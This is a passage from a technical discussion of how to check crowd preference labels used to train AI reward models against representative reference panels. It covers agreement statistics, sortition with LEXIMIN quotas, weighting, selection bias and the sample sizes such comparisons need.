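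Some criteria also conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the reply to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted it to explain the relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core contains neither request, so a developer who used it couldn't tell that participants had disagreed about religion. Hitzig and colleagues note that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. In their follow-up study, the full and core scores ranked about 90% of reply pairs the same way, so the choice of version made little difference on average, but it could still matter a great deal on the few items where a minority feels strongly.

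### Minority views in model-written summaries

Organisers who collect thousands of comments often use a language model to summarise them, and might then draw rules or criteria from the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whose opinions such summaries represent. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Several models summarised the opinions, and a separate model scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

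Every summarising model represented the opinions of self-described minorities less well than other opinions. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, whoever held them, and these scored on average 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When they picked opinions at random in the same proportions, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the result. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models in the main test differed by less than 0.1 in overall quality.

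The scoring model is the weakest part of this evidence. Its scores correlated with people's own ratings at about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the next best model, but that is still a loose match. It may give low scores to hesitant or unusual opinions even when the summary includes them. A summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will also cover rare views only briefly, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

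The omission is serious if the summary will serve as a reference, because analysts can't find a bias against a value that the reference leaves out. Organisers should therefore keep the original statements and ask panel members, including those in the minority, whether the summary represents them.

### Keeping the reference independent

The panel must not see the crowd's labels before it gives its judgments. If members learn that 60% of raters chose reply A, some may treat the figure as a hint about the right answer. The share of the panel choosing A will then move towards 60%, and the labels will look more accurate than they are. Facilitators and the people who write the briefing shouldn't see the labels either.

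Crowd labels can also influence a reference indirectly. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. If a model is trained on one crowd's choices, some of that crowd's tastes may affect how it interprets a panel's rules. Analysts could repeat the ranking with models from different developers, though all of them may have had similar training.

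A crowd can't provide an independent check on itself. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, sometimes used the crowd's judgments as the standard for a group of raters within it, but they excluded that group's ratings to avoid comparing it partly with itself. CoVal's test on new replies served a similar purpose, since participants had written the criteria after reading the original replies.

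### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is the signed difference in preference share on each item:

difference = crowd's share for A − panel's share for A

The difference is 60% − 40%, or +20 points, on the basic income item. Analysts can average the differences over all shared items, but the average is informative only if A is the same kind of reply on every item. Suppose the crowd leans 20 points further than the panel towards one-sided replies. If A is the reply that appeared on the left, the differences will be +20 on some items and −20 on others, and will average about zero. Analysts should instead choose a feature, such as one-sidedness, and call the reply that has more of it A. They should choose the feature before looking at the results, because almost any set of differences will correlate with some feature by chance.

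Agreement doesn't require a consistent meaning for A. Analysts can count the items on which the crowd's majority matches the panel's, or calculate how often a random rater and a random panel member would make the same choice. If p is the crowd's share for A and q is the panel's, that probability is

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

For basic income, agreement between individuals is 48%. If the panel had matched the crowd exactly, with 60% for A, agreement would have been only 52%. A difference that reverses the majority therefore lowers agreement by just four percentage points, so this measure is a poor way to detect bias on contested items.

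Agreement can also look high because one answer is far more common than the other. If two groups each mark 10% of replies as unsafe, entirely at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a widely used correction, removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 88% would then give a kappa of only 0.33. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar gap in four sets of texts where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Coders agreed more than 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was below 0.45. Each set had only 100 texts, so changing one label could move alpha considerably. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining where annotators disagree, rather than relying on a single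 coefficient.

### A line from crowd shares to reference shares

With enough shared items, analysts can also ask whether the difference follows a regular pattern. They can fit the line

logit(reference share) = a + b × logit(crowd share)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit of a share is the reward gap that fits it under the Bradley-Terry rule, so 60% becomes 0.41 and 40% becomes −0.41. The line therefore also relates the rewards a model would learn from the crowd to those it would learn from the panel.

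The constant a is a bias that applies to every item. If reply A is always the more one-sided reply, a negative value means the panel likes one-sided replies less than the crowd does. The slope b measures how decided the panel is relative to the crowd. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a crowd share of 80% corresponds to a reference share of 67%, and 20% corresponds to 33%. Both groups then have the same favourite on each item, but the crowd is too decided.

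We can't separate a from b using a single item. Both lines in this table fit the basic income item, but their predictions for other items differ widely.

| Crowd's share for A | Panel's share if a = −0.81 and b = 1 | Panel's share if a = −0.61 and b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 26% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 64% | 52% |
| 90% | 80% | 62% |

Noise in the crowd shares also lowers b. When each share comes from a few labels, some of the highest are high only by luck, and the panel's shares on those items won't be as extreme. If V is the true variance of the crowd's logits across items and E is the variance added by noise, the fitted slope will be roughly

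fitted b = true b × V / (V + E)

Suppose the true slope is 1 and V is 0.6. With ten labels per item and shares near 50%, E is about 0.4, so the fitted slope is about 0.6. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the crowd is far too decided. With 100 labels per item, E falls to about 0.04 and the fitted slope rises to 0.94. Many datasets have only one label per item, so every crowd share is 0% or 100% and its logit is infinite. In that case, analysts need a statistical model that uses the individual votes and pools information across similar items.

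The panel can also lower the slope. Panel members who have no opinion and guess will pull the panel's shares towards 50%, making the crowd look too decided by comparison. Analysts should check how many panel members reported having no preference before they attribute a low slope to the crowd.

Statisticians have long used this kind of line to check predicted probabilities. Neither Rastogi and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues fitted one to their crowd and expert judgments, so the case for using one on preference labels rests on mathematics rather than a trial.

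### How high agreement can go

Even perfect labels wouldn't agree completely with a panel, because the panel makes mistakes too. Suppose that two independent panels judge the same items, each item has a right answer, and each panel gives the wrong one with probability e. The panels agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = agreement between panels

If the two panels agree on 80% of items, each panel's error rate, e, is about 11.3%. A perfect set of labels would then match either panel on only 88.7% of items.

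| Agreement between the panels | Each panel's error rate | Highest agreement for a perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 94.7% |

A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, so the agreement between two annotators (80% in this example) is not a ceiling on the model's performance, though researchers often treat it as one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators applied the same rule with a lot of random error, and a model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The average kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, compared with 0.16 between the two annotators. The model always gave the more likely answer, so its disagreements with an annotator came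 mostly from that annotator's random errors, while disagreements between the annotators came from the random errors of both.

The panel's error rate also lets analysts estimate the crowd's. If the crowd's majority matches the panel on c of the items, and the errors are independent, the crowd's error rate is

f = (1 − e − c) / (1 − 2e)

With e at 11.3%, a crowd that matches the panel on 70% of items is wrong on about 24% of them, not 30%.

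These formulas depend on strong assumptions. Panels that share a slanted briefing may agree more often, and so appear more accurate than they are. Variation in item difficulty also matters. Two panels would also agree on 80% of items overall if they never erred on half of them and agreed on only 60% of the other half. The average error rate would then be 13.8%, and the ceiling would drop to 86.2%.

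The assumption that both sets are equally noisy can fail with real labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators judged preference pairs that already had human labels. Without help from language models, they matched the original labels on 81% of the objective items and 76% of the potentially controversial ones. If both sets were equally noisy, the ceilings on agreement with the original labels would be 89.4% and 86.1%. But people assisted by language models and by similar examples matched the original labels on 93% of the objective items. Either the original labels were cleaner than the unassisted ones, or the assisted labels repeated some of the original mistakes.

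On questions of value, the right answer in these formulas can only mean the choice that most of the target population would make under the panel's conditions. If the population is almost evenly divided, two good panels will often have different majorities by chance, so comparing the share of each panel that chose each option is more useful than counting how often their majorities agree.

### Separating the people from the discussion

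The panel's judgments before discussion show how much of a gap comes from who was asked and how much from the discussion. Suppose now that the panel's share for reply A is 52% before discussion and 40% afterwards, and that outside events have had no effect. The gap from the crowd's 60% then divides into two parts:

60 − 40 = (60 − 52) + (52 − 40)

Eight points of the gap come from who was asked, and 12 from the discussion. The developer could reduce the first part by finding different raters, but that alone wouldn't be enough because the discussion accounts for more of the gap.

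The split is valid only if the crowd and the panel saw identical replies, instructions and answer options. If the panel's first questionnaire let people say "no preference" and the crowd's didn't, part of the eight points would come from that difference. The split also assumes that rating the replies a second time doesn't in itself change people's answers. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that research on language technology very rarely reports how often annotators give the same judgment when asked again, so developers can't assume that this effect is small. They would need a control group, as in a deliberative poll, to measure it.

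The panel's figures from before and after discussion must also come from the same people. Suppose 52 of 100 members prefer A at first, and 20 members then drop out, 16 of them supporters of A. Of the remaining 80, only 36, or 45%, preferred A to begin with. If 40% of them prefer A after discussion, support appears to have fallen by 12 points, but seven of those points come from people leaving and five from discussion.

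Even under ideal conditions, the 12 points measure the effect of discussion on this panel, and discussion might have affected the crowd's raters differently. If some of those raters went through the same process and their support for A fell from 60% to 50%, discussion would account for ten points of the gap and the remaining difference between the groups for the other ten. The total would still be 20 points, but the split depends on which group's change the analyst measures.

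Real data for the whole calculation are hard to find. In STELA, Bergman and colleagues collected ratings before and after discussion, but no separate crowd rated the same conversations. Rastogi and colleagues had crowd labels and reference values for the same images, but the experts who supplied the reference values did not deliberate as a panel.

### Crowd raters against experts

Rastogi and colleagues compared their crowd with the experts using precision and recall. They treated an image as flagged if a group's most common score was at or above a threshold X:

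- Precision is the share of flagged images that the experts had labelled unsafe.
- Recall is the share of the experts' unsafe images that the group flagged.

At a threshold of 0, a group flags every image, so recall is 100%. Precision is about 24%, roughly the share of images that most experts considered unsafe. Raising the threshold lowers recall and usually raises precision.

The results differed by type of content. On images involving bias, such as stereotypes, the crowd often saw harm where the experts saw none, and precision was lower than for sexual or violent images. On violent images, the crowd was often more lenient than the experts. For 25% of all the images, most experts chose "safe" but the crowd chose "unsafe". Rastogi and colleagues note that in an earlier study of chatbot conversations, however, expert labels leaned further towards "unsafe" than the crowd's. A developer therefore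 can't assume that crowds are generally stricter or more lenient than experts.

A group may agree poorly with experts just because it uses the scale differently. Suppose experts label the worst four of ten images unsafe. One group gives only those four a score of 2 or more. Another ranks the images in the same order but gives the worst seven at least 2 and only the worst four at least 3. At a threshold of 2, the second group's precision is 57%, because the experts label four of the seven images it flags unsafe. At a threshold of 3, it agrees with them perfectly.

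White raters in the study appeared to use a different threshold. They gave scores of 3 or 4 less often than other ethnic groups, but when they did, the experts were more likely to agree that the image was unsafe. Latino raters had lower precision and lower recall than others at almost every threshold. A different threshold would normally raise one and lower the other, so it can't fully explain their results.

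The remaining explanations are a different view of harm or careless rating. Careless raters should disagree with one another as well as with the experts, so the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders can help distinguish the two. The ratio was 1.38 for Black raters from Generation Z, which suggests a shared view that many other raters didn't hold. It was 0.99 for Latino raters as a whole, but this doesn't prove carelessness, because a broad ethnic group may contain several different views.

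Mishra and colleagues reanalysed these images, measuring precision at each exact score rather than at or above a threshold. If a group uses the scale to express severity as the experts understand it, images it scores 2 should be unsafe more often than images it scores 1, and images it scores 3 more often than those it scores 2. A threshold can hide a failure of this pattern, because the images scored 4 may raise the precision of everything scored 2 or more. The researchers measured how steadily precision rose with the score and how reliably a group gave unsafe images higher scores than safe ones.

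With the experts as the reference, the Latino and East Asian groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. They could broadly tell unsafe images from safe ones, but their finer distinctions didn't match the guidelines. When the researchers replaced the experts' judgments with those of the rest of the crowd, the Black groups did worst on both measures. The ratings were the same in both analyses, so their quality can't explain why different groups came last. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgment does.

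Mishra and colleagues also applied the method to a dataset of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, again using the rest of the crowd as the reference. Precision rose less steadily for groups who considered religion important and for LGBTQ+ groups. Members of these groups may recognise attacks that others miss, or react to language that others consider harmless. The scores alone don't show which explanation applies, so the researchers also recommend qualitative research and warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

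Another of their suggestions could undermine that warning. To improve data for training on guidelines, they propose selecting from every group the raters whose scores best follow differences in severity. This would keep every group in the dataset, but if the guidelines also define severity, it could remove the members of each group who disagree with the guidelines. Before dropping a rater, a developer should read the items where the rater's scores didn't follow severity and ask the rater to explain some of the choices.

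## Who is sampled and how answers are weighted

Whether a group of raters is representative depends on the population it is compared with. A developer might want its reward model to reflect all adults in a country, the people who use its assistant, or the people most exposed to harm from the replies. Suppose that 30% of adults use the assistant, and that 55% of users but 35% of non-users prefer reply A in the basic income example. Then 41% of all adults prefer it. The crowd's figure of 60% is 5 points above the users' and 19 points above the public's, so the same labels could pass a check against users and fail one against all adults.

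Users have the best claim to be sampled on matters such as tone and clarity, which affect only them. All adults have a better claim when replies also affect people who never use the assistant, for instance by influencing how users vote on a basic income. Earlier training also partly determines who the users are, because people who dislike an assistant's replies tend to leave. A developer who samples only the remaining users may hear mostly from people who already agree with it.

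The people most exposed to a harm are often a small minority. A group that makes up 2% of adults would supply about 20 members of a panel of 1,000 and about three of a panel of 145. If the group's judgment is especially important, the developer has to recruit it separately and then decide how much weight to give its view, because no sampling method can determine that weight.

### What each kind of recruitment allows

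Statisticians can generalise from a sample without further assumptions only if they know everyone's chance of selection and nobody's chance is zero. Recruitment for labelling tasks and panels rarely meets this standard, but some methods come closer than others.

| Recruitment | How people get in | What their answers can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience crowd | They sign up with a labelling company | Claims about these raters, and experiments that randomly vary the wording or layout | How common a view is outside the crowd |
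| Quota sample | They volunteer, and organisers accept them until each demographic target is full | Population estimates, if volunteers resemble other people with the same traits | Whether they do |
| Purposive recruitment | Organisers seek out members of affected groups | The discovery of objections and values that others missed | How many members of the group share them |
| Sortition | Organisers invite people at random and draw a panel from those who accept | Population estimates on the same condition as a quota sample, with less room for organisers to pick favourites | The views of those who declined |

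STELA's 44 participants could show that some Latino Americans object to the term "illegal aliens", but not what percentage do. A developer would have to ask a larger sample to find out.

### Refusal and dropout

Random invitations don't produce a random panel, because people decide whether to accept. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people and draw the panel by lottery from the pool of those who accept. Some groups, such as college graduates, accept more often than others and are overrepresented in the pool.

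Small differences in willingness to take part can cause a large bias. Suppose the public is evenly divided between replies A and B, but 3% of those who prefer A accept the invitation, compared with 4% of those who prefer B. Then only 43% of volunteers will prefer A.

Some people also drop out after being selected by lottery. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropout in three American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out disproportionately often. Months can pass between selection and the first meeting, and the researchers think illness, childcare, work and transport problems probably explain many of the losses.

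Organisers often keep alternates, but they must choose them before they know who will leave. Assos and colleagues used records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. They simulated many possible sets of dropouts, then chose the alternates who would best restore the panel's demographic balance on average. On data from real assemblies, this method gave better balance than the usual rules of thumb, with fewer alternates.

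An alternate matches the person they replace only on the traits that organisers recorded. If people with unpredictable shifts drop out and people of the same age and education with steady jobs replace them, the panel's recorded makeup will stay the same, but its judgements may change. Paying for childcare and transport might therefore do more to keep the panel representative than a longer list of alternates.

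### Why more raters don't cure selection

The 20-point gap in the basic income example is large, but a much smaller bias also limits what a crowd can tell a developer. Suppose that people's choices have a variance of 0.25, as they do when opinion is evenly divided, and that selection shifts the crowd's average by 5 percentage points. Adding the squared bias to the noise, as before, gives a mean squared error for n independent raters of

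0.05² + 0.25/n = 0.0025 + 0.25/n

A random sample of m people has no bias, so its mean squared error is 0.25/m. Setting this equal to the crowd's mean squared error gives the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as the crowd.

| Crowd raters | Mean squared error | Equally accurate random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0050 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00275 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 0.002525 | 99 |
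| Unlimited | 0.0025 | 100 |

A thousand raters give an estimate as accurate as a random sample of 91 people, and adding more raters can never raise that above 100. Halving the bias to 2.5 points, if the developer could do it, would help far more, because it would raise the limit to 400.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of any sample's average:

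error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and giving a particular answer, such as preferring A. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. Without it, even a tiny ρ can cause a large error. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one based on about 400 people chosen at random.

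Preference datasets are much smaller, so an even weaker correlation is enough to bias their results. If 1,500 raters are meant to represent 230 million adults who are evenly divided, a ρ of 0.00026 produces an error of 5 percentage points. Analysts can't detect this from the labels, because everyone in the dataset chose to take part. They need outside information, such as an election result or a better sample.

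Matching a sample to the population on demographic traits may not remove non-response bias. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 election. The survey company chose respondents from its own pool to resemble the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but their answers still understated Trump's vote in every state. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate about as accurate as one from 19 randomly sampled voters, and the 88 in Wyoming about as accurate as one from 17. Chooi left out the survey's weights because they used the election results, so these figures reflect matching without weighting.

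Selection may not explain the whole error. The survey's estimates were typically off by about 5 points for Kamala Harris and 13 for Trump, so many respondents must have named neither candidate. Some may have been Trump supporters who didn't want to say so, which would be measurement bias. *Big data, big problems* (2021) criticises Meng's framework for leaving out survey errors other than sampling bias. Meng also says the formula applies only when the recorded answers can be trusted.

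According to the same critique, a large survey with a biased average can still be useful for purposes such as following trends or comparing regions. Likewise, labels from a crowd that always favours one-sided replies by 5 points could correctly show that a new assistant is more one-sided than the old one, but they would not accurately measure how much one-sidedness the public will accept.

### Drawing a panel with quotas

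Sortition corrects a skewed pool with quotas, which are upper and lower limits on how many panel members may have each trait. Suppose 40% of the population are graduates, but a pool of 200 volunteers contains 140 graduates and 60 non-graduates. For a panel of 20, the organisers might require exactly eight graduates. Each graduate's inclusion probability, or chance of joining the panel, is then 8/140 (5.7%), while each non-graduate's is 12/60 (20%).

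When quotas cover only one trait, the organisers can hold a separate lottery for each group. Real panels have quotas for gender, age, education and several other traits, and each volunteer counts towards all of them. Older methods filled the panel one person at a time while trying to avoid choices that would make the quotas impossible to meet. Flanigan and colleagues tested one of these methods on ten real assemblies and found that in nine it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection.

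Their own method, LEXIMIN, draws from a lottery over complete panels that all meet the quotas. It chooses the lottery that makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, breaking ties by comparing the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on. In the ten assemblies, the least likely volunteer's chance of selection was between 26% and 65% of the equal chance everyone would have had in a lottery without quotas.

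LEXIMIN is designed to be fair to volunteers, which isn't quite the same as representing the public. If the quota in the example allowed seven to nine graduates, LEXIMIN would always pick nine, because graduates have the lowest chance of selection and a ninth place raises it to 6.4%. Graduates would then make up 45% of the panel, compared with 40% of the population. Organisers who want an accurate benchmark should therefore set narrow quotas for any trait likely to affect the judgments.

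Quotas on separate traits also don't ensure that combinations of those traits are properly represented. A panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but too few young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, identify a further problem. Many different lotteries give volunteers the same inclusion probabilities, and the usual software picks one that uses only a few panels. Whether one volunteer gets in can then depend heavily on whether another does. The researchers repeatedly removed one trait from the quotas of real assemblies and checked whether the panels still had a suitable balance on it. For many traits, the usual version of LEXIMIN had no chance at all of producing one. Spreading the same inclusion probabilities over as many panels as possible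 gave better results.

Volunteers can also manipulate LEXIMIN, because they report their own traits. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN raises low selection probabilities without limiting high ones, so a volunteer who falsely claims a rare set of traits can gain a very high chance of being picked. If a panel will influence a widely used AI system, organisers should check volunteers' traits where they can.

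### Turning inclusion probabilities into weights

A panel of 20 leaves out 180 of the 200 volunteers. If all 200 have already judged the replies, analysts can keep everyone's answers and weight each person by their inclusion probability. For example, if 70% of the graduates and 50% of the non-graduates prefer A, A's unweighted share is 64%. With the weights, graduates make up 40% of the total and non-graduates 60%, so A's share is 58%, which is also its average share over all the panels the lottery could draw.

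Survey statisticians usually do the opposite and divide by the inclusion probability, so someone with a one in 1,000 chance of selection stands for 1,000 people. That makes sense if the sample comes from the target population. Here the lottery draws from a skewed pool and gives the highest probabilities to people who are underrepresented in it. Dividing the panel's answers by these probabilities would recreate the pool's 64% and undo the quotas.

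Uneven weights reduce precision, because the average depends more heavily on a few people. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

In the example, the weights add up to 20 and their squares add up to 2.857. The effective sample size is therefore 20²/2.857, or 140. The weighted estimate from all 200 volunteers is about as precise as an estimate from 140 equally weighted people, and much more precise than one from a panel of 20.

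*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this formula reflects only how uneven the weights are, whereas Meng's version of effective sample size also accounts for selection bias. If a bias of 5 percentage points remained after weighting, the mean squared error would be 0.0025 + 0.25/140, and the 200 volunteers would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 58 people drawn at random. Analysts who report an effective sample size of 140 should say that it assumes no remaining bias.

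### What weights assume

Weighting can correct the proportions of graduates and non-graduates, but not a difference between the non-graduates who volunteered and those who didn't. Suppose that 50% of the non-graduates who volunteered prefer A, compared with 40% of other non-graduates, and that the graduates who volunteered are typical of all graduates. The true share for A is then about 52%, but the weighted estimate is still 58%. Weights remove selection bias only if, within each demographic cell (a group of people who share the traits used for weighting), those who answered have the same preferences on average as those who didn't.

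Demographic traits may be weak predictors of the attitude that matters. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested this with 1,151 people in the United Kingdom. They used LEXIMIN to draw panels of 40 and compared each panel's levels of concern about climate change with those of the whole group. The table shows the average number of members whose level of concern would have had to differ for the panel to match the group.

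| Quotas used | Members who would have to differ |
|---|---|
| None (random draw) | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic and geographic traits | 3.8 |
| The same traits and party affiliation | 3.6 |
| The same traits, party affiliation and climate concern | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than random draws, and adding party affiliation barely helped, even though party and climate concern were moderately related. The researchers treated their respondents as the whole population, so the random draws had no selection bias for quotas to correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much demographic quotas would help with a pool skewed on climate concern.

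A reference panel on AI could apply the same lesson by setting a quota for attitudes to AI. Participants in Chain of Alignment were much less worried about AI than the public, and the organisers could have based such a quota on a national survey. They would still have had to assume that worried people who join an AI project resemble worried people who don't.

### Democratic Preference Optimization

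In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (February 2026), Sana, Wu and Wells tried both a panel and weights on real preference data. They call their method Democratic Preference Optimization. They judged the results against the 75 clauses from Collective Constitutional AI, which came from a different group of people.

The preference data came from PRISM. At each turn of a conversation, the researchers paired every reply with each reply that the same person had scored lower, which gave 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters. They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each quota to miss its target by up to a tenth of the target's value. The largest panel they could draw from these raters within those limits had 145 members.

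The researchers trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on four versions of the data:

| Version | Raters | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Full pool, weighted by inclusion probability | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| One panel drawn with LEXIMIN | 145 | 5,737 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 |

They used direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-5.2 then wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. The four trained models and the original untrained one answered every question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers by how well they followed the clause. It ranked each set five times, with the answers in a new random order each time.

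Among the 8B models, the model trained on the panel beat the one trained on the full pool 61.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 63.4%) and the one trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time. The model trained on the weighted pool beat the full-pool model only 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%). The ranking from best to worst was the same at all three model sizes: panel, US sample, weighted pool, full pool and untrained model.

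The panel's large lead over the weighted pool is puzzling. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels LEXIMIN could have drawn, training on a panel has the same objective as training on the weighted pool. A rater with a 10% chance of selection appears in one panel in ten, which averages out to a weight of 10%. Both methods therefore represent the same mix of people on average, so the panel's advantage must come from something else, such as which panel happened to be drawn or how the models learn from a small dataset.

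Dataset size is a plausible explanation. Every model received 3,538 training updates, which amounted to two passes through the full pool's pairs, about 12 through the US sample's and about 20 through the panel's. The models trained on the smallest datasets, with the most repetition, ranked highest.

Sana and colleagues also checked whether the models trained on smaller datasets did better because training had changed them more. Training had moved the panel model's parameters by 0.275% of their original overall size and the US-sample model's by 0.291%, compared with 0.240% for the full pool and 0.235% for the weighted pool. The researchers retrained the panel and US-sample models with 2,200 and 2,100 updates respectively, so that all four had changed by about the same amount. The ranking stayed the same, and the panel model's lead over the US-sample model shrank only from 0.341 to 0.315 on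 a score that counts how many of the other four models a model beats on average.

This makes it unlikely that larger changes explain the whole result, but even in the shorter training, the panel model went through its data about 12 times. A better control would be a model trained on ratings from 145 raters drawn at random from the full pool. If it also beat the full-pool model by a wide margin, sortition wouldn't explain the result.

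Sana and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the questions and rankings, so the intervals don't measure how much the result would change with a different panel or another training run. With only one panel, nobody can tell whether 61.8% is typical of panels drawn this way or unusually good.

The panel also probably did not do better because it represented Americans better. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. The quotas made the panel resemble US adults on seven traits, but treating it as a US panel assumes that a British graduate, for example, judges replies as an American graduate would. PRISM's US sample did not require this assumption, yet the model trained on it did worse.

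Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN may have helped by protecting rare groups and treating people with identical traits equally. However, these are properties of the lottery, and once the participants are drawn, other people's chances of being selected don't affect the training data.

The weighted model's small lead of two points may come partly or entirely from removing the extra influence of prolific raters, which is a simpler explanation than demographic balance. In the full pool, every comparison counted equally, so people who made more comparisons had more influence. The researchers prevented this in both the weighted and panel versions. Training another model on the full pool with equal weight for each rater would separate the two effects.

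The judge, GPT-5.2, adds more uncertainty. It usually gave similar rankings when it saw the same answers again, but this consistency doesn't show that Americans would agree with it. It also chose the longer answer 53.7% of the time, a mild preference but large enough to matter for a result of 52.0%. The clauses are mostly broad points of agreement, and the researchers started from models without earlier training as assistants. A model could therefore win by giving clearer answers, regardless of whose preferences it had learned.

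A stronger test would draw perhaps ten panels by sortition and ten random groups of 145, train a model on each, and ask a fresh sample of Americans to compare the answers. PRISM already contains the preference data for this, so the main extra costs would be training the models and paying the judges.

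## How many people, groups and items a comparison needs

A panel may represent the target population well and still be too small to show that its judgments differ from the crowd's. Discussion is slow and expensive, so deliberating panels tend to be small. Before recruiting anyone, organisers should work out how large a difference a panel of the planned size could detect.

### The smallest gap a panel can detect

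Suppose the crowd's share for reply A is about 50%, based on so many labels that its random error is negligible. A panel judges the same item, and analysts test whether its share is different. By convention, they call a gap significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time when the two groups really agree. The test's power is its probability of finding a gap of a given size if that gap exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. The number of independent judgments this requires is

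n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / gap²

where p is the panel's share, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Near 50%, a 10-point gap requires 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 judgments. The 20-point gap in the basic income example requires only 49, but a 5-point gap requires 784.

By the same formula, the smallest gap that a panel of n people can detect with 80% power is 1.4/√n near 50%, or 21 points for 44 independent people. Significant results from small panels also exaggerate the gap. With 44 people, an observed gap must be at least about 15 points to be significant, so if the true gap is 10 points, every significant result will overstate it.

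Few preference datasets have enough labels per item to make the crowd's random error negligible. If the crowd's share comes from 1,000 labels, the panel needs about 244 members to detect a 10-point gap. If it comes from 196 labels or fewer, no panel is large enough, because the crowd's random error alone is too large to detect that gap. Many datasets have only one label per item, so analysts can only draw conclusions about averages over many items.

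### What group discussion costs

People who have discussed a reply together no longer give independent judgments, since a persuasive speaker may have moved everyone in the room. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if groups differ only by chance and 1 if every group is unanimous. The design effect is the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance of the panel's average. For groups of m people,

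design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

STELA's groups averaged 5.5 people. If the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, the design effect is 1.45, and detecting a 10-point gap takes 285 people in 52 groups instead of 196 independent people.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | People needed | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 196 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 1.23 | 241 | 44 |
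| 0.1 | 1.45 | 285 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 373 | 68 |

Larger groups increase the design effect. With 12 people in each group and the same correlation, it is 2.1, and the organisers need about 412 people. But they would need fewer groups (35), which could save money if moderators are expensive.

Each community in STELA discussed its own samples, so far fewer than the study's 44 participants judged any one of them. Even if all 44 had judged the same item, a design effect of 1.45 would make them equivalent to about 30 independent people, and the comparison could detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. With eight groups, analysts can't measure the variation between groups precisely, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the smallest detectable gap to around 30 points.

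The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and measurements from panels judging AI replies are hard to find. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* addresses the same problem in another field by listing correlations for 39 patient characteristics, which other researchers can use to plan their studies. It reports correlations rather than design effects because design effects depend on group size and so don't transfer easily between studies.

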